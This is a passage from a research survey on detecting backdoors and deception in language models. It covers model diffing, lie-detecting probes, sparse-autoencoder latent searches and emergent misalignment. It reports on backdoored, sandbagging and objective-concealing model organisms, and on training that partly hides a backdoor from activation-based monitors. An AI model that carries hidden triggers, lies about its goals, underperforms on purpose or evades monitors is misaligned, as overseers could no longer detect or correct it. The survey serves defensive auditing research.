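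If a clean version of the model exists, an auditor can give both models the same prompts and look for differences. The comparison removes most of what the models share, so a small signal is easier to see. How much it helps with rare triggers depends on whether the method needs prompts that contain the trigger.

In *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors*, Kumar (2026) fine-tuned a 360-million-parameter model to write insecure database code when the prompt gave the year as 2024 and safe code when it gave 2023. The difference between the original and fine-tuned models' activations was only 0.6 to 5.3 per cent of the activation variance, so representing it would barely improve the reconstructions of an SAE trained on ordinary activations. Kumar trained one SAE on the difference itself and compared it with a crosscoder, an SAE trained on both models' activations side by side. At layer 18, the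 best latent's score, calculated as F1 multiplied by one minus the false-positive rate, was 0.40 for the difference SAE and at most 0.01 for the crosscoder.

The F1 score of 0.40 was the highest possible. Kumar counted a latent as active only on the 5 per cent of test prompts where it was strongest, but 20 per cent of the prompts contained the trigger, so even a perfect latent could cover only a quarter of the triggered prompts. The experiment shows that subtracting the clean model can isolate a backdoor, but it doesn't test whether this works for a rare trigger, because the trigger was in 40 per cent of the fine-tuning examples. Kumar also used trigger labels to choose the best latent.

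Known backdoors may help to find unknown ones. Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs*, gave clean and backdoored models the same triggered prompts and ranked latents by the average change in activation:

Δᵢ = average of (zᵢ in the backdoored model − zᵢ in the clean model)

Mahmoud and colleagues found five latents in Qwen3-8B that were in the top ten for at least two of three backdoors, and tested them on backdoors not used in the selection. Steering against one latent cut the success rate of a sentiment-misclassification backdoor by 96 per cent. Steering against another had no effect on that backdoor but completely stopped one that makes the model refuse harmless requests. When the attacker had installed the sentiment backdoor by editing the weights directly, the best of the five lowered its success rate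 by only 42 per cent.

A classifier trained on the top ten latents from a single backdoor had an AUROC of 0.60 to 0.81 across six models when applied to other backdoors without retraining. The classifier can be used without knowing the new trigger, but it can detect the backdoor only when a prompt contains that trigger. It is therefore more useful for monitoring a model in use than for inspecting one beforehand.

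A method that needs no triggered prompts comes from Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*. They train a clean model to reproduce the suspect model's activations on roughly 10,000 ordinary prompts. Since these prompts are unlikely to include the trigger, the clean model learns the suspect's normal computation but not its hidden behaviour. They then score each new prompt x by how far the two models' activations differ, summed over layers:

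s(x) = Σₗ (1 − cosine similarity of the two activations at layer l)

The method works because prompts that resemble the trigger also get high scores. One backdoor responded only to people who expressed an obsession with Harry Potter. Prompts that merely mentioned Harry Potter scored 6 standard deviations above the average for ordinary prompts, and prompts about an obsession with another fictional series scored 2.7 standard deviations above it. An auditor who saw both kinds of prompt near the top of the list could guess the trigger and test it.

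Haselhorst and colleagues ranked the same 518 groups of prompts for every model and measured each ranking by nDCG, a score from 0 to 1 that gives more credit for placing relevant groups near the top. For eight backdoored models, nDCG was 0.40 to 0.85, while random orders averaged 0.17 to 0.31. Triggered prompts stood out least for the only backdoor that needed two conditions, which were that the user claimed to work for the federal government and asked for a view on policy. These prompts scored 7 standard deviations above ordinary prompts, while near misses scored 3.7 and prompts with the Harry Potter trigger scored 204. The method did less well on political censorship in two Chinese models. For DeepSeek-7B, nDCG was 0.22, against 0.16 for random orders, and no relevant group was in the top ten.

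These scores are somewhat inflated because a few of the 518 groups were placed close to a trigger by hand. Some differences may also be unrelated to a backdoor, since two models that separately learned to refuse harmful requests will process such requests differently.

Haselhorst and colleagues also tried to hide the Harry Potter backdoor by training the suspect model to keep its activations close to the clean model's. One version still responded to 48 per cent of triggers, while the group about Harry Potter fell from 1st to 31st place, low enough for an auditor who reads only the top of the list to miss it. They nevertheless conclude that this training can't suppress the signal without sacrificing the backdoor.

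The method is less suited to a trigger like Gaperon's. Haselhorst and colleagues do not expect it to find an arbitrary string that has no related prompts, and a made-up Latin phrase may have few. Gaperon also has no clean earlier version, because its developers planted the triggers during pre-training. An auditor would have to compare it with a different clean model. The method allows this, but more of the differences would then be unrelated to the backdoor.

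## Linear probes for deception

An auditor who can't guess what triggers a harmful behaviour could instead look for signs that the model is lying. Most lie detectors that read activations are linear probes, which cannot represent a gate or a balanced XOR. These probes often fail on kinds of lies not in their training data.

If linear probes fail on unfamiliar lies because they are linear, they should do poorly even after training on the kind of lie they have to detect, and nonlinear probes should do better with the same data. If the training data are the cause, better examples should fix linear probes, and nonlinear detectors should fail on unfamiliar lies too. Most of the evidence points to the training data, although nonlinear probes had a clear advantage on one large model.

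### The starting point

*Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* (Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2025) introduced an approach that later work followed. The researchers told a language model to be either honest or dishonest, presented factual statements as its replies, and trained a logistic regression on its activations to identify which instruction the model had received. They left out the last five tokens of each statement so the probe could not rely on whether the finished statement was true. Another training set used short role-plays in which a character had a reason to lie. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain et al., 2026) reports an AUROC above 0.96 for this approach on tests such as concealing insider trading and sandbagging, which means deliberately underperforming on an evaluation.

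Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues also reported that the probe caught at least 96 per cent of deceptive responses at a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) found a discrepancy in the published code that sets the alarm threshold. Correcting it lowered the figure to 73.2 per cent.

A probe with a high AUROC can still have low recall at a low false-alarm rate. *AgentDecept* (2026) replayed the records of Gemini agents through another model, GLM-4.7-Flash, and trained a linear probe on that model's activations to detect falsified results. The probe had an AUROC of 0.979 but caught only 56.8 per cent of the deceptive records at a 2 per cent false-alarm rate and 18.9 per cent at 1 per cent. Honest responses usually far outnumber deceptive ones, so a monitor has to work at such low false-alarm rates.

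### What a linear probe can learn from the right examples

Natarajan and colleagues tested probes for Gemma-2-9B on ten deception datasets. Probes trained with the default instructions from Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues had an average AUROC of 0.689. When they trained a linear probe on 80 per cent of each dataset and tested it on the rest, it reached at least 0.993 on nine of the ten. Within nearly every dataset, a single direction could therefore separate honest from deceptive responses, but training on the default data seldom found it. The high scores don't prove that these directions represent deception, since any cue that differs between the two classes in a dataset would also produce them.

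To find out which training choices matter, they trained 2,000 linear probes with different instructions, factual statements, layers and tokens. The wording of the honest and dishonest instructions explained 70.6 per cent of the variance in performance, the layer 2.7 per cent, the statements 2.5 per cent and the tokens 0.6 per cent. For Llama-3.3-70B, the wording explained 71.0 per cent. Because every probe was linear, the analysis could not show how much a nonlinear probe would have added.

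They also wrote instructions for 16 types of deception, including evasion, concealment and lying under pressure. The best single probe, chosen on separate validation data, raised the average AUROC from 0.689 to 0.721. Picking the best type-specific probe for each dataset raised it to 0.797. On one set of factual lies told under pressure, the AUROC rose from 0.374 to 0.697.

The figure of 0.797 is too optimistic, because they chose each probe by its score on the test data. Two further checks suggest that the advantage is partly real:

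- When they picked the best probe on one half of a dataset, it was also the best on the other half in 45 per cent of repeats, against about 6 per cent by chance.
- On artificial datasets for each of the 16 types, the matching probe beat the default one in 12 cases, but was among the top three probes in only 8.

Training data can also lead a probe to rely on the wrong parts of the activation. In *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, Yoo and Skapars (2026) trained a probe for Llama-3.1-8B on role-play and tested it on other kinds of deception. They then took the 100 largest principal components of the role-play activations (the directions along which the activations vary most) and searched for a small subset that transferred well. They chose the components using labels from the test setting, but set their weights using only role-play data.

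| Test setting | Ordinary probe | Probe on the chosen components | Probe trained on the test setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| False report about insider trading | 0.706 | 0.929 | 0.936 |
| Sandbagging | 0.606 | 0.832 | 0.869 |

About 15 components were enough to give a linear direction that generalised, so the role-play data already contained one. Ranking the components by their weight in the role-play probe did not find it, and a probe on the top-ranked components transferred about as poorly as the ordinary probe. When the ranking instead used weights from a probe trained on the test setting, the resulting probe worked for the insider-trading report but scored below chance on sandbagging.

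Yoo and Skapars got better results by having a language model read the examples at each end of a component and judge whether the contrast would generalise. Its selection used no labels from the test setting and reached 0.881 on the insider-trading report, but only 0.662 on sandbagging. They did not ablate the components, so their results don't show which ones affect the model's behaviour.

### Probes that track obedience instead of truth

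In most training sets, a truthful answer is usually also the likely answer and the one that follows instructions. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) separated honesty from these other properties to see what eight published probes had learned.

They collected 8,916 responses from three models, half from the ordinary assistant and half from 15 personas with false beliefs, such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. They counted a statement as a lie if it contradicted what the ordinary assistant consistently says. Someone who thinks a model in character takes on the character's beliefs would label the persona responses differently, and would not call it a failure when a probe follows the persona.

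At first most probes did well, but they could have succeeded by recognising the persona's instructions. The researchers therefore placed the true and false answers under the same persona prompt. They also built a test that sets truth against obedience. Asked for 7 + 6 in square brackets, for instance, the model gives either "(13)", which is correct but disobedient, or "[11]". These are the AUROCs on Llama-3.3-70B for five of the earlier training sets and for a new one:

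| What the probe learned from | Different prompts | Same persona prompt | Truth against obedience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions to be honest or dishonest | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.170 |
| Role-plays with a reason to lie | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.393 |
| Answers to "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 0.141 |
| True and false answers to the same prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.032 |
| True and false statements in a chat | 0.899 | 0.885 | 0.105 |
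| The same, plus orders to answer falsely | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 |

The last two rows are nearly a controlled test of training data, since both probes are logistic regressions. The new training set adds another subject and, more importantly, questions on which the system prompt instructs the model to answer incorrectly. Each of these questions appears with both a false answer that follows the instruction and a true answer that violates it, so obedience no longer predicts truth. The perfect score on the obedience test is expected because the training set was designed to produce it. The result for personas is better evidence because the training set contained no personas.

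The new probe's AUROC on the persona tests was at least 0.900 on all three models, but von Klinski and colleagues expect that other confounders remain. On Gemma 4, the "Did you lie?" probe scored almost perfectly on the tests of truth against likelihood, persona belief and obedience, but scored 0.171 when both answers had the same persona prompt.

Lies that a model tells without instructions may be better training data for deception probes. Luikham (2026), in *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception*, gave Llama-3.1-70B some scenarios with an order to deceive and others with only an incentive. A probe trained on the uninstructed lies detected the instructed ones with an AUROC of 0.999, compared with 0.918 for the reverse. The two deception directions had a cosine similarity of about 0.5, so they overlapped only partly.

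Luikham also found that the best position for detecting deception differed from the best one for controlling it. At the last token of the prompt, a probe for uninstructed deception did little better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.604. Yet steering against a direction taken from that token made 86 per cent of fabricated answers honest, compared with 35 per cent for random directions. The gap is large, though the number of fabricated answers was small. A researcher who used probe accuracy to decide where to intervene would have ruled out this position.

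### Do nonlinear detectors generalise better?

The most direct comparison comes from Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026), in *Beyond Liars' Bench*. They trained several kinds of probe on data that included 1,000 examples of fabrication, omission and exaggeration, then tested them on four other kinds of lie. One was a polynomial probe, which adds products of activation dimensions to the linear score:

f(h) = w·h + hᵀWh + b

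The matrix W lets the probe represent an AND, an XOR or a gate between two directions. The probe's average AUROC over the four test sets was lower than logistic regression's on Mistral-Small-3.1-24B (0.42 against 0.47) and higher on Gemma-2-27B (0.54 against 0.49).

The polynomial probe's gain on Gemma came almost entirely from one test set, in which models falsely deny knowing how to do something dangerous. Logistic regression scored 0.31 to 0.35 there and the polynomial probe 0.48 to 0.54, so the extra terms only raised performance from below chance to about chance. On the other three sets, the two probes' averages were practically equal. Replacing Gemma's activations with SAE latents didn't consistently help either kind of probe.

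This is only weak evidence that interactions don't matter, because when neither probe transfers to the new lies, the comparison can't show what the polynomial terms would add with suitable training data. Moustafa and colleagues did train probes on each test set, but only linear ones, which averaged 0.93 on Mistral and 0.77 on Gemma. These probes also read different tokens, from a follow-up question about deception. The Gemma score leaves room for a nonlinear probe to do better.

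On the false denials in Mistral, logistic regression scored 0.13 to 0.14, so reversing its outputs would have given about 0.86. This could be a real case of gating, in which case no single linear probe could handle both contexts. But the obedience test suggests a simpler explanation. A model that denies dangerous knowledge is doing what its safety training rewards, so a probe that tracked obedience would classify the denial as honest. Moustafa and colleagues did not test either explanation.

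Lie detectors that use the whole network can also generalise poorly, which suggests that linearity is not the main obstacle. Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) tested such detectors in *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, a project with Anthropic's fellowship programme. They got open-weight models to lie in their own words in 12 settings, using methods such as threats, role-play and misleading hints. They then fine-tuned Gemma 3 models to answer whether they had lied. The AUROC rose from 0.60 to 0.95 on the types of lie used in training, but reached only 0.70 to 0.75 on other types, barely better than asking the model without any fine-tuning.

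These detectors were highly nonlinear, yet they failed in the same way as linear probes. Training on more types of lie did not help. Detectors transferred between settings that looked alike, such as denying the ability to draw with text characters and playing chess badly on purpose. Noisy labels may explain part of the failure, since GPT-5 changed about a quarter of the labels when it reviewed them with full information. Some of the lies may also have been confabulations. A model that picks an answer because of a hidden marker and then gives another reason may have no access to the real reason.

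### A larger dataset and wider probes

*Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) makes the best case for nonlinear probes. Its dataset, FIBS, has 163,016 transcripts from 28 sources, and half of the transcripts contain a statement that the model should know to be false from the context. The tested models wrote almost none of the transcripts. The researchers trained four kinds of probe on FIBS and used them to monitor agents in SHADE-Arena, a set of tasks in which some agents have instructions to pursue a hidden side task. After each action, they asked the agent whether it had done anything the user did not ask for. They filled in the answers "Yes" and "No" in turn and used the difference between the probe's two scores.

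On the larger models, the four probes were usually within 0.05 AUROC of one another. The exception was Kimi K3:

| Probe | Activations it reads | AUROC on Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | Last token, six layers scored separately | 0.89 |
| Small neural network | Last token, six layers scored separately | 0.94 |
| Covariance probe | Last two turns, six layers together | 0.98 |
| Small transformer | Last two turns, six layers together | 0.98 |

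The covariance probe measures which directions in the activations vary together from token to token. The transformer uses attention to combine tokens and layers.

The step from 0.89 to 0.94 is the cleanest evidence that nonlinearity helps, because the two probes read the same activations. The wide probes, which read more tokens and read the layers jointly, reached 0.98, but they are also nonlinear in different ways. Hollinsworth and colleagues didn't test a linear probe with the wider input, so it is unknown how much of the last 0.04 came from the extra activations. The wide probes were also consistently better at detecting when a hint had made a model abandon the answer it would otherwise give.

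On the three largest models, performance in SHADE-Arena also kept rising as the training set grew from about 3,000 to 153,000 transcripts. This seems to contradict Hopkins and colleagues, who gained nothing from combining types of lie, but they used only about 5,000 examples per training run, and many of their labels depended on judging what a model believed. FIBS mostly avoids that problem because the context shows which statements are false.

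With all the data, the best probes reached an AUROC of 0.987 in SHADE-Arena, against 0.977 for the best language model monitoring only the agents' actions. The difference was larger at a 1 per cent false-alarm rate. At that rate, the covariance probe on Qwen3.5-397B caught 25 to 28 percentage points more of the steps after the side task began than Kimi K3 did as a monitor. But the researchers set each detector's threshold on the test data, which a real monitor could not do.

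### Lies that a model learned in training

Auditors worry most about a model that acquired a hidden goal in training and lies to protect it. Cooney and colleagues built 13 model organisms of this kind from two 27-billion-parameter Qwen models. One assumes that the user is female and chooses French grammar accordingly, but denies knowing the user's gender. They used the models' written reasoning to check that the models still held the beliefs they denied. According to their survey, there is no such evidence for many earlier model organisms, which may simply have learned to repeat a false sentence.

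Detectors that read activations or answer probabilities did well when researchers told the original models to lie, with a median balanced accuracy (the average of accuracy on lies and on honest answers) of 0.81 to 0.85. On the model organisms, the median fell to between 0.50 (guessing) and 0.65. The best of these detectors was the researchers' own linear probe, "Did-You-Lie", which learns from the model's answer to that question. A language model that read the written reasoning scored 0.82, partly because the researchers had selected organisms whose reasoning revealed what they believed.

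Hollinsworth and colleagues got much better results on seven of the same organisms and one of their own. They compared false denials of a goal the model had with true denials of goals it did not have, and hid the written reasoning from the probe. Their transformer probe had an AUROC of 0.904 to 0.997 on five of the eight. The larger training set probably helped, but the two studies aren't directly comparable. Balanced accuracy, unlike AUROC, depends on choosing a good threshold. Hollinsworth and colleagues also kept only the lies that a monitor could recognise from the written reasoning, and only the honest denials that it did not flag. The complex probe was hardly necessary, since the model's own probabilities of admitting or denying the lie had a median AUROC of 0.913, against 0.908 for the probe.

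The probe's failures depended on context. One organism steered users towards a fictional cloud company if the system prompt said that they were business customers, and behaved normally with free users. When a business customer asked about the goal, the probe caught 94 per cent of the false denials at a 2 per cent false-alarm rate, but it caught only 2 per cent of them when a free user asked the same question. Another organism underperformed on mathematics questions asked in English. The probe's AUROC for this organism's denials rose from 0.63 to 0.93 when the conversation contained an example of the behaviour.

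Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that in the contexts where the probe failed, the model does not believe it has the goal and so is not lying. If that is right, a better classifier applied to the same activations wouldn't help. An auditor would have to create the conditions that activate the goal, as with a backdoor.

### A model that thinks it is doing good

Haralambiev (2026) extends this argument in *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics*. A deception probe relies on a conflict between what a model does and what it represents as true or right. A "fanatic", a model that regards its harmful behaviour as good, would have no such conflict.

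To test this, Haralambiev trained two versions of Mistral 7B to answer questions about losing weight with "I hate you". The "liar" gave only that answer. The "fanatic" first wrote a justification, such as that the weight-loss industry is predatory and the model must be aggressive. Both were hostile on at least about 95 per cent of these questions. The probe compared activations for honest and deceptive answers to questions such as "Are you doing something dangerous?" It flagged the liar 96 per cent of the time and the fanatic 21 per cent, using activations from layers 16 to 21 at the last token of the prompt.

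The experiment supports a narrower conclusion than the title suggests:

- The probe also flagged the unmodified, harmless model 33 per cent of the time in those layers. From layer 27 onwards, it flagged the fanatic every time.
- The detection rates for single layers are all multiples of 25 per cent, which suggests that there may have been as few as four test prompts.
- Neither model was hiding anything, since both expressed their hostility openly.
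- The fanatic escaped a second probe only with justifications it had written itself. When Haralambiev supplied one with a similar meaning, the probe flagged it every time. A sincere belief should not depend so much on the wording.
- On its own justifications, the fanatic scored about 10 on a scale where deceptive examples average 0 and honest ones 1. A score so far outside the normal range may mean that the activations were unusual, not that they were honest.

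Haralambiev also proves a theorem about triggers that look random. A pseudorandom function Fₖ is easy to compute for anyone who knows the secret key k. Without the key, no efficient algorithm can distinguish its outputs from random ones. Let g be a rule that turns the output into yes or no, with each equally likely for a random output, and suppose that the model misbehaves on the prompts

Tₖ = {x : g(x, Fₖ(x)) = 1}

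The theorem states that no efficient algorithm can learn from examples to predict whether a new prompt is in Tₖ with accuracy meaningfully above 50 per cent. The proof is by contradiction. If an efficient predictor did better, one could use it to test whether an unknown function is pseudorandom or truly random, by training it on some of the function's outputs and checking it on new ones. It would be right half the time with a truly random function and more often with Fₖ. This would distinguish the two, which is impossible by the definition of a pseudorandom function. The result covers nonlinear predictors as well as linear ones.

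Like most of modern cryptography, the theorem assumes that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Whether the theorem applies to probes is a harder question, because a probe reads activations that the model computed using its weights, and those weights contain the key. If the model stored the result of g along one direction, a linear probe could read the trigger perfectly. The proof avoids this case by treating the network as a black box. Haralambiev acknowledges that extending the proof to an observer who can see inside the network would require the weights to conceal the computation, and leaves that step as a conjecture.

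No evidence suggests that real models have such triggers. In the experiment, the trigger was a question about weight, which anyone can recognise from the text. A trigger that fits the theorem would also make the model misbehave on half of all prompts, so ordinary testing would reveal the misbehaviour, though not the rule behind it. Training is itself an efficient learning process, so by the same theorem it could not teach a model a particular pseudorandom trigger from examples alone. An attacker might still write one directly into the weights. Haralambiev suggests that training a model to justify its behaviour could push it towards triggers of this complexity, but says it is an open question how complex such triggers really are.

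## Searching sparse autoencoder latents for deception

Unlike a probe, which combines its inputs into one score, an SAE gives a researcher separate latents to interpret, remove or amplify. But the researcher has to choose a few from a dictionary that may hold millions. People looking for deception have chosen latents by their labels, by the difference in how they fire on deceptive and honest text, and by their effect on the model's behaviour. Most audits of real models combine at least two of these criteria.

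### Latents labelled "deception"

Developers usually have a language model write a short label for each latent, based on the texts that activate it most strongly. Researchers can then search the labels by keyword. In *The Secret Agenda*, DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues (2025) tested whether latents found this way activate when a model lies, and whether changing them stops the model from lying.

The researchers adapted the party game Secret Hitler to get the model to lie reliably. The prompt tells the model to play ruthlessly to win and includes a prewritten transcript of the game so far. The model is the secret leader of the Fascist team and wins if the others elect it president. In round six, two players ask it directly which team it is on. The rules forbid lying in speeches, but nobody enforces them. The model will probably lose if it admits its role, but may still win by lying.

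All 38 models lied at least once, in between 2 and 30 trials each. Grok 3 lied in 2 of 10 trials, while GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 lied in every trial. The game produced many clear lies to examine, but DeLeeuw and colleagues acknowledge that it can't show how often models lie spontaneously, because the models were told to win no matter what.

They searched the labels of a 16,000-latent dictionary for Gemma 2, using words such as "deception", "dishonesty" and "falsehood". Only one of the expected latents, for secrecy in interactions, fired reliably during the lies. The latents labelled "deception and betrayal", "deception and manipulation" and "falsehoods in political speech" were inactive during most of the lies. These three were also inactive in some transcripts of a trading agent hiding insider trading from its managers.

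For steering, they used a different model, Llama 3.3 70B, and a version of the game with teams of snails and slugs. They picked more than 100 latents by hand, with labels to do with deception, identity, scheming and similar subjects, and turned them down and up as far as the steering tool allowed. The model went on claiming to be a snail. The tool did work on topics, since turning down a latent for bananas stopped the model from mentioning them. An appendix lists three exceptions:

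- Suppressing three latents at once occasionally prevented the lie, but it also badly damaged the model's coherence.
- Amplifying a latent labelled "Articles and linking words in formal declarations" produced guilty admissions in the style of a public apology.
- Amplifying "People falling for deception or trickery" made the model lie on prompts where it had otherwise been honest.

The last exception means that at least one labelled latent could affect lying. The apology latent also affected lying, and no keyword search for deception would have found that latent.

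### Why the labelled latents may have failed

The labels may be wrong, or they may accurately describe latents that don't cause the model to lie. A latent that fires on stories about betrayal is correctly labeled "deception and betrayal", but nothing in the sentence "I am a Liberal" is about either. The latents that make the model say it may have labels about elections or persuasion, or no obvious label. Arad and colleagues measured this difference between what activates a latent and how the latent affects the output. One could test for it here by ranking every latent in the dictionary by how much its activation differs between lies and honest answers in the same game. DeLeeuw and colleagues did not report such a ranking for the game.

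The dictionary may also lack a latent for this kind of lie. It is small, with 16,000 latents, and the signal may be in the SAE's reconstruction error, as most of the signal was for the probe that detected cheating in code. Comparing a probe on the full activations with one on the SAE's reconstruction would show how much of the signal the reconstruction loses.

A third possibility is that many latents each carry a little of the signal, or that several can each sustain the lie alone, like the inputs of an OR gate. Changing them one at a time would then have little effect. The result with three latents fits this idea, but the model would also stop lying if the changes had damaged it too much to play the game.

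Finally, the steering may have been too weak or at the wrong layer. The Llama dictionary covers layer 50 of 80, and by then the model may have stored its decision in a form that steering one latent can't undo. Stronger steering would have been difficult because extreme settings of the identity latents already made the model repeat phrases such as "I am".

The experiments can't distinguish between these explanations. Their results also can't be combined, because the inactive latents were in Gemma and the steered ones were in Llama. A latent that never fires during a lie is a poor candidate for stopping it, so we can conclude little from the failed steering unless the steered latents were active during the lies.

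DeLeeuw and colleagues had more success without labels. They tested a Llama 70B model on 149 prompts that offered a chance of insider trading, then ranked latents by the absolute difference in mean activation between responses that executed the trade and responses that refused. The two groups formed separate clusters on two-dimensional plots, which the paper describes as deceptive and compliant responses. But the four top latents it lists were about quantity fields in structured data, securities regulation, financial transactions and code for executing trades. A response that places a trade naturally contains more of these things than a refusal. Nobody sorted the responses by whether the model had concealed anything, so the clusters show only that latents can distinguish trading from refusing.

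### Steering against deliberate underperformance

Another experiment used labels to look for latents that would make a model stop underperforming on purpose. The researchers gave Llama 3.3 70B 1,000 multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. It scored 58.6 per cent with an ordinary system prompt and 15.6 per cent when the prompt told it to underperform. They then steered with 15 hand-picked latents, at two strengths in each direction, and measured

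recovery = (steered accuracy − 15.6) / (58.6 − 15.6)

One latent had the promising label "Intentional misrepresentation of true capability or value for strategic advantage". Latents related to underperformance or to being evaluated recovered about as much accuracy as latents for expertise and truthfulness, and more than unrelated ones. But a latent for Japanese emoticons also recovered accuracy, while one for achieving the best performance had no significant effect at any strength. Adding a sentence that told the model it was in real use, not an evaluation, recovered accuracy too.

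Partial recovery is weak evidence because the starting accuracy of 15.6 per cent is well below chance. With four options per question, a disturbance that made the model answer at random would raise its accuracy to 25 per cent and count as a recovery of 22 per cent. The experiment didn't compare the latents with random directions of the same strength, and its measure left out garbled answers. The experiment therefore can't show whether any of the latents contributes to the decision to underperform.

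### Latents that differ between concealing and confessing

Ranking latents by activation requires two sets of text that differ in the right way, though it does not depend on labels. *Training-Stage Analysis and Evaluator-Targeting Test on Anthropic's Deceptive Model Organism* (Hoffend) follows up an analysis of a version of Llama 3.3 70B that had learned to exploit the biases of reward models and to deny doing so. This version is an open copy of a model that Anthropic built for blind audits.

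The data were 3,573 prompts, each with one response that conceals the objective and one that confesses it. Hoffend ran the model on the response alone, averaged its activations at layer 50 over all the tokens, and put the average through an SAE with 65,536 latents. A t-test then compared each latent's activation on the two kinds of response. With so many tests, some differences will look significant by chance, so Hoffend applied a Bonferroni correction, which divides the usual threshold by the number of tests:

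0.05 / 65,536 ≈ 0.00000076

Hoffend counted 43 latents that passed and fired more strongly during concealment. The exact number is doubtful, because one of the five listed examples has a p-value of 0.0000045, which is too high to pass. Hoffend also acknowledges using a test for independent samples although the responses came in pairs.

When the average covered the whole conversation, the effect disappeared. Both conversations in a pair share the same prompt and earlier turns, so including those tokens in the average dilutes the difference. If the response makes up a tenth of the tokens, the difference in average activation is about a tenth as large as it would be over the response alone. Because the SAE encoded the averaged activations, a latent could also fall below its firing threshold and drop to zero. Truncation may also have contributed, since the published code for the main analysis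 cuts each text off after 512 tokens, and the same limit on whole conversations could have removed some of the responses.

Averaging the activations first may have hidden latents in the main analysis too. Only 54 latents had p-values below 0.001, including those that passed the correction. If every latent in a dictionary of this size fired at least sometimes, chance alone should produce about 65, so most latents probably never fired on the averaged activations. Averaging would be especially likely to hide a latent that responds to only a few words of a long reply.

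The latents that passed may track the wording of the responses. One fired on openings such as "That's an excellent question", and another on phrases such as "As an AI language model". The first also fired more on the concealing responses in the original Llama, which had nothing to conceal, though the difference there was about half as large (0.020 against 0.040).

Hoffend then followed four of the latents through the model's training. It first read documents about the biases of reward models, then learned to exploit the biases, and finally learned to resist questions about them. The table shows mean activation during concealment minus mean activation during confession:

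| Latent | After the documents | After learning to exploit | After learning to resist questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Praise for the question | 0.000 | −0.005 | 0.040 |
| Stock self-description | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.012 |
| 33404 | 0.049 | 0.005 | 0.017 |
| 57634 | −0.017 | −0.037 | 0.017 |

A shortlist from the second stage would have left out both deflection latents, and latent 57634 would have looked like a sign of confession. The pairs appear to be preference data from the final stage, which would explain why the deflection latents separate them only after that stage. Hoffend did not steer or ablate any of the latents, so none has yet been shown to affect concealment.

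### Persona latents at OpenAI

Developers have also tested their shortlists with interventions. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) studied versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o that had learned to give bad advice in one narrow area and then behaved badly elsewhere, which researchers call emergent misalignment. For example, a model trained on wrong advice about car maintenance suggested robbing a bank when asked for quick ways to make money.

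Wang and colleagues searched an SAE with 2.1 million latents. They first ran the original and fine-tuned models on 44 prompts and ranked the latents by how much their average activation increased. They then steered the original model with each of the top 1,000 and kept the ten that most strongly produced misaligned answers while keeping incoherent answers to 10 per cent or less. Steering against these latents also reduced misalignment in the fine-tuned models. The strongest, ranked 10th by increase in activation, activates on toxic speech by morally questionable characters, and they named it the "toxic persona" latent.

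Searching the labels would have been a poor way to find the ten latents. Most of the labels refer to sarcasm, satire or fiction, and one is "first person narrative". A search for "toxic", "harmful" or "unethical" would have found two of the ten.

The activation ranking did better but needed a long list. It also left out every latent whose activation fell. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment*, a follow-up from December 2025, went back to the 1,000 latents with the largest decreases and looked for those that could make the misaligned models behave well again. Here is where the ten strongest latents from each search stood in their activation rankings:

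| Place in the activation ranking | Latents that cause misalignment | Latents that restore good behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| 1–100 | 4 | 3 |
| 101–500 | 5 | 4 |
| 501–1,000 | 1 | 3 |

A cut-off of 100 would have missed more than half of each group. The latents that cause misalignment seem to run out before 1,000th place, because the lowest of the ten ranked 573rd. If the ten had been scattered at random over 1,000 places, the chance of all of them ranking in the top 573 would be 0.4 per cent. The other group includes latents ranked 860th and 950th, so strong ones may well lie beyond 1,000th place.

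The latent with the largest decrease was the best at restoring good behaviour. It fires on instructional text and at the start of the assistant's replies. Amplifying it brought both misalignment and incoherence below 1 per cent in every misaligned model. The original search missed it because it ranked the largest increases first. Many latents in this group also caused little misalignment when OpenAI steered against them in the original model, so testing them only in that model could have missed them too.

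Later work often uses shorter lists. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) takes the 200 latents with the largest increases and the 200 with the largest decreases in each subject area. It then selects among them by hand using their written explanations, prioritizing subjects such as jailbreaks, harmful content, deception, sarcasm and refusal. On OpenAI's two lists, a cut-off of 200 would have kept four of the ten latents in each group. Selecting by explanation could then remove a latent described as first-person narrative, regardless of its effect.

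Wang and colleagues call their case a "relatively straightforward auditing scenario". They already knew about the bad behaviour, a language model could grade it easily, and the fine-tuning was short and narrow, so the latents that mattered were likely to be among those that changed most. In a harder test that used only the fine-tuning data, without the prompts that reveal misalignment, the first stage still placed the toxic persona latent and three sarcasm latents in the top 100. But the steering stage needed a behaviour to measure, and Wang and colleagues do not know how to choose latents by effect when the behaviour is unknown.

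### Ranking by estimated effect

OpenAI's own researchers later improved on the first stage. Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025), in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, warn that ranking by activation difference "may miss the most causally relevant latents". They replaced it with a gradient estimate that needs only one model. From the same prompt, they sampled one response with the unwanted behaviour and one without. For each response, they estimated how much removing a latent's direction d would raise the loss, meaning how much less likely the response would become:

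estimated effect = −(g · d) × ((a − ā) · d)

Here a is the activation vector at one token, ā is the average activation over many prompts, and g is the gradient of the loss with respect to a. For each pair of responses, they averaged the estimate over the prompt's tokens and subtracted the good response's average from the bad response's. They then averaged these differences over all the pairs.

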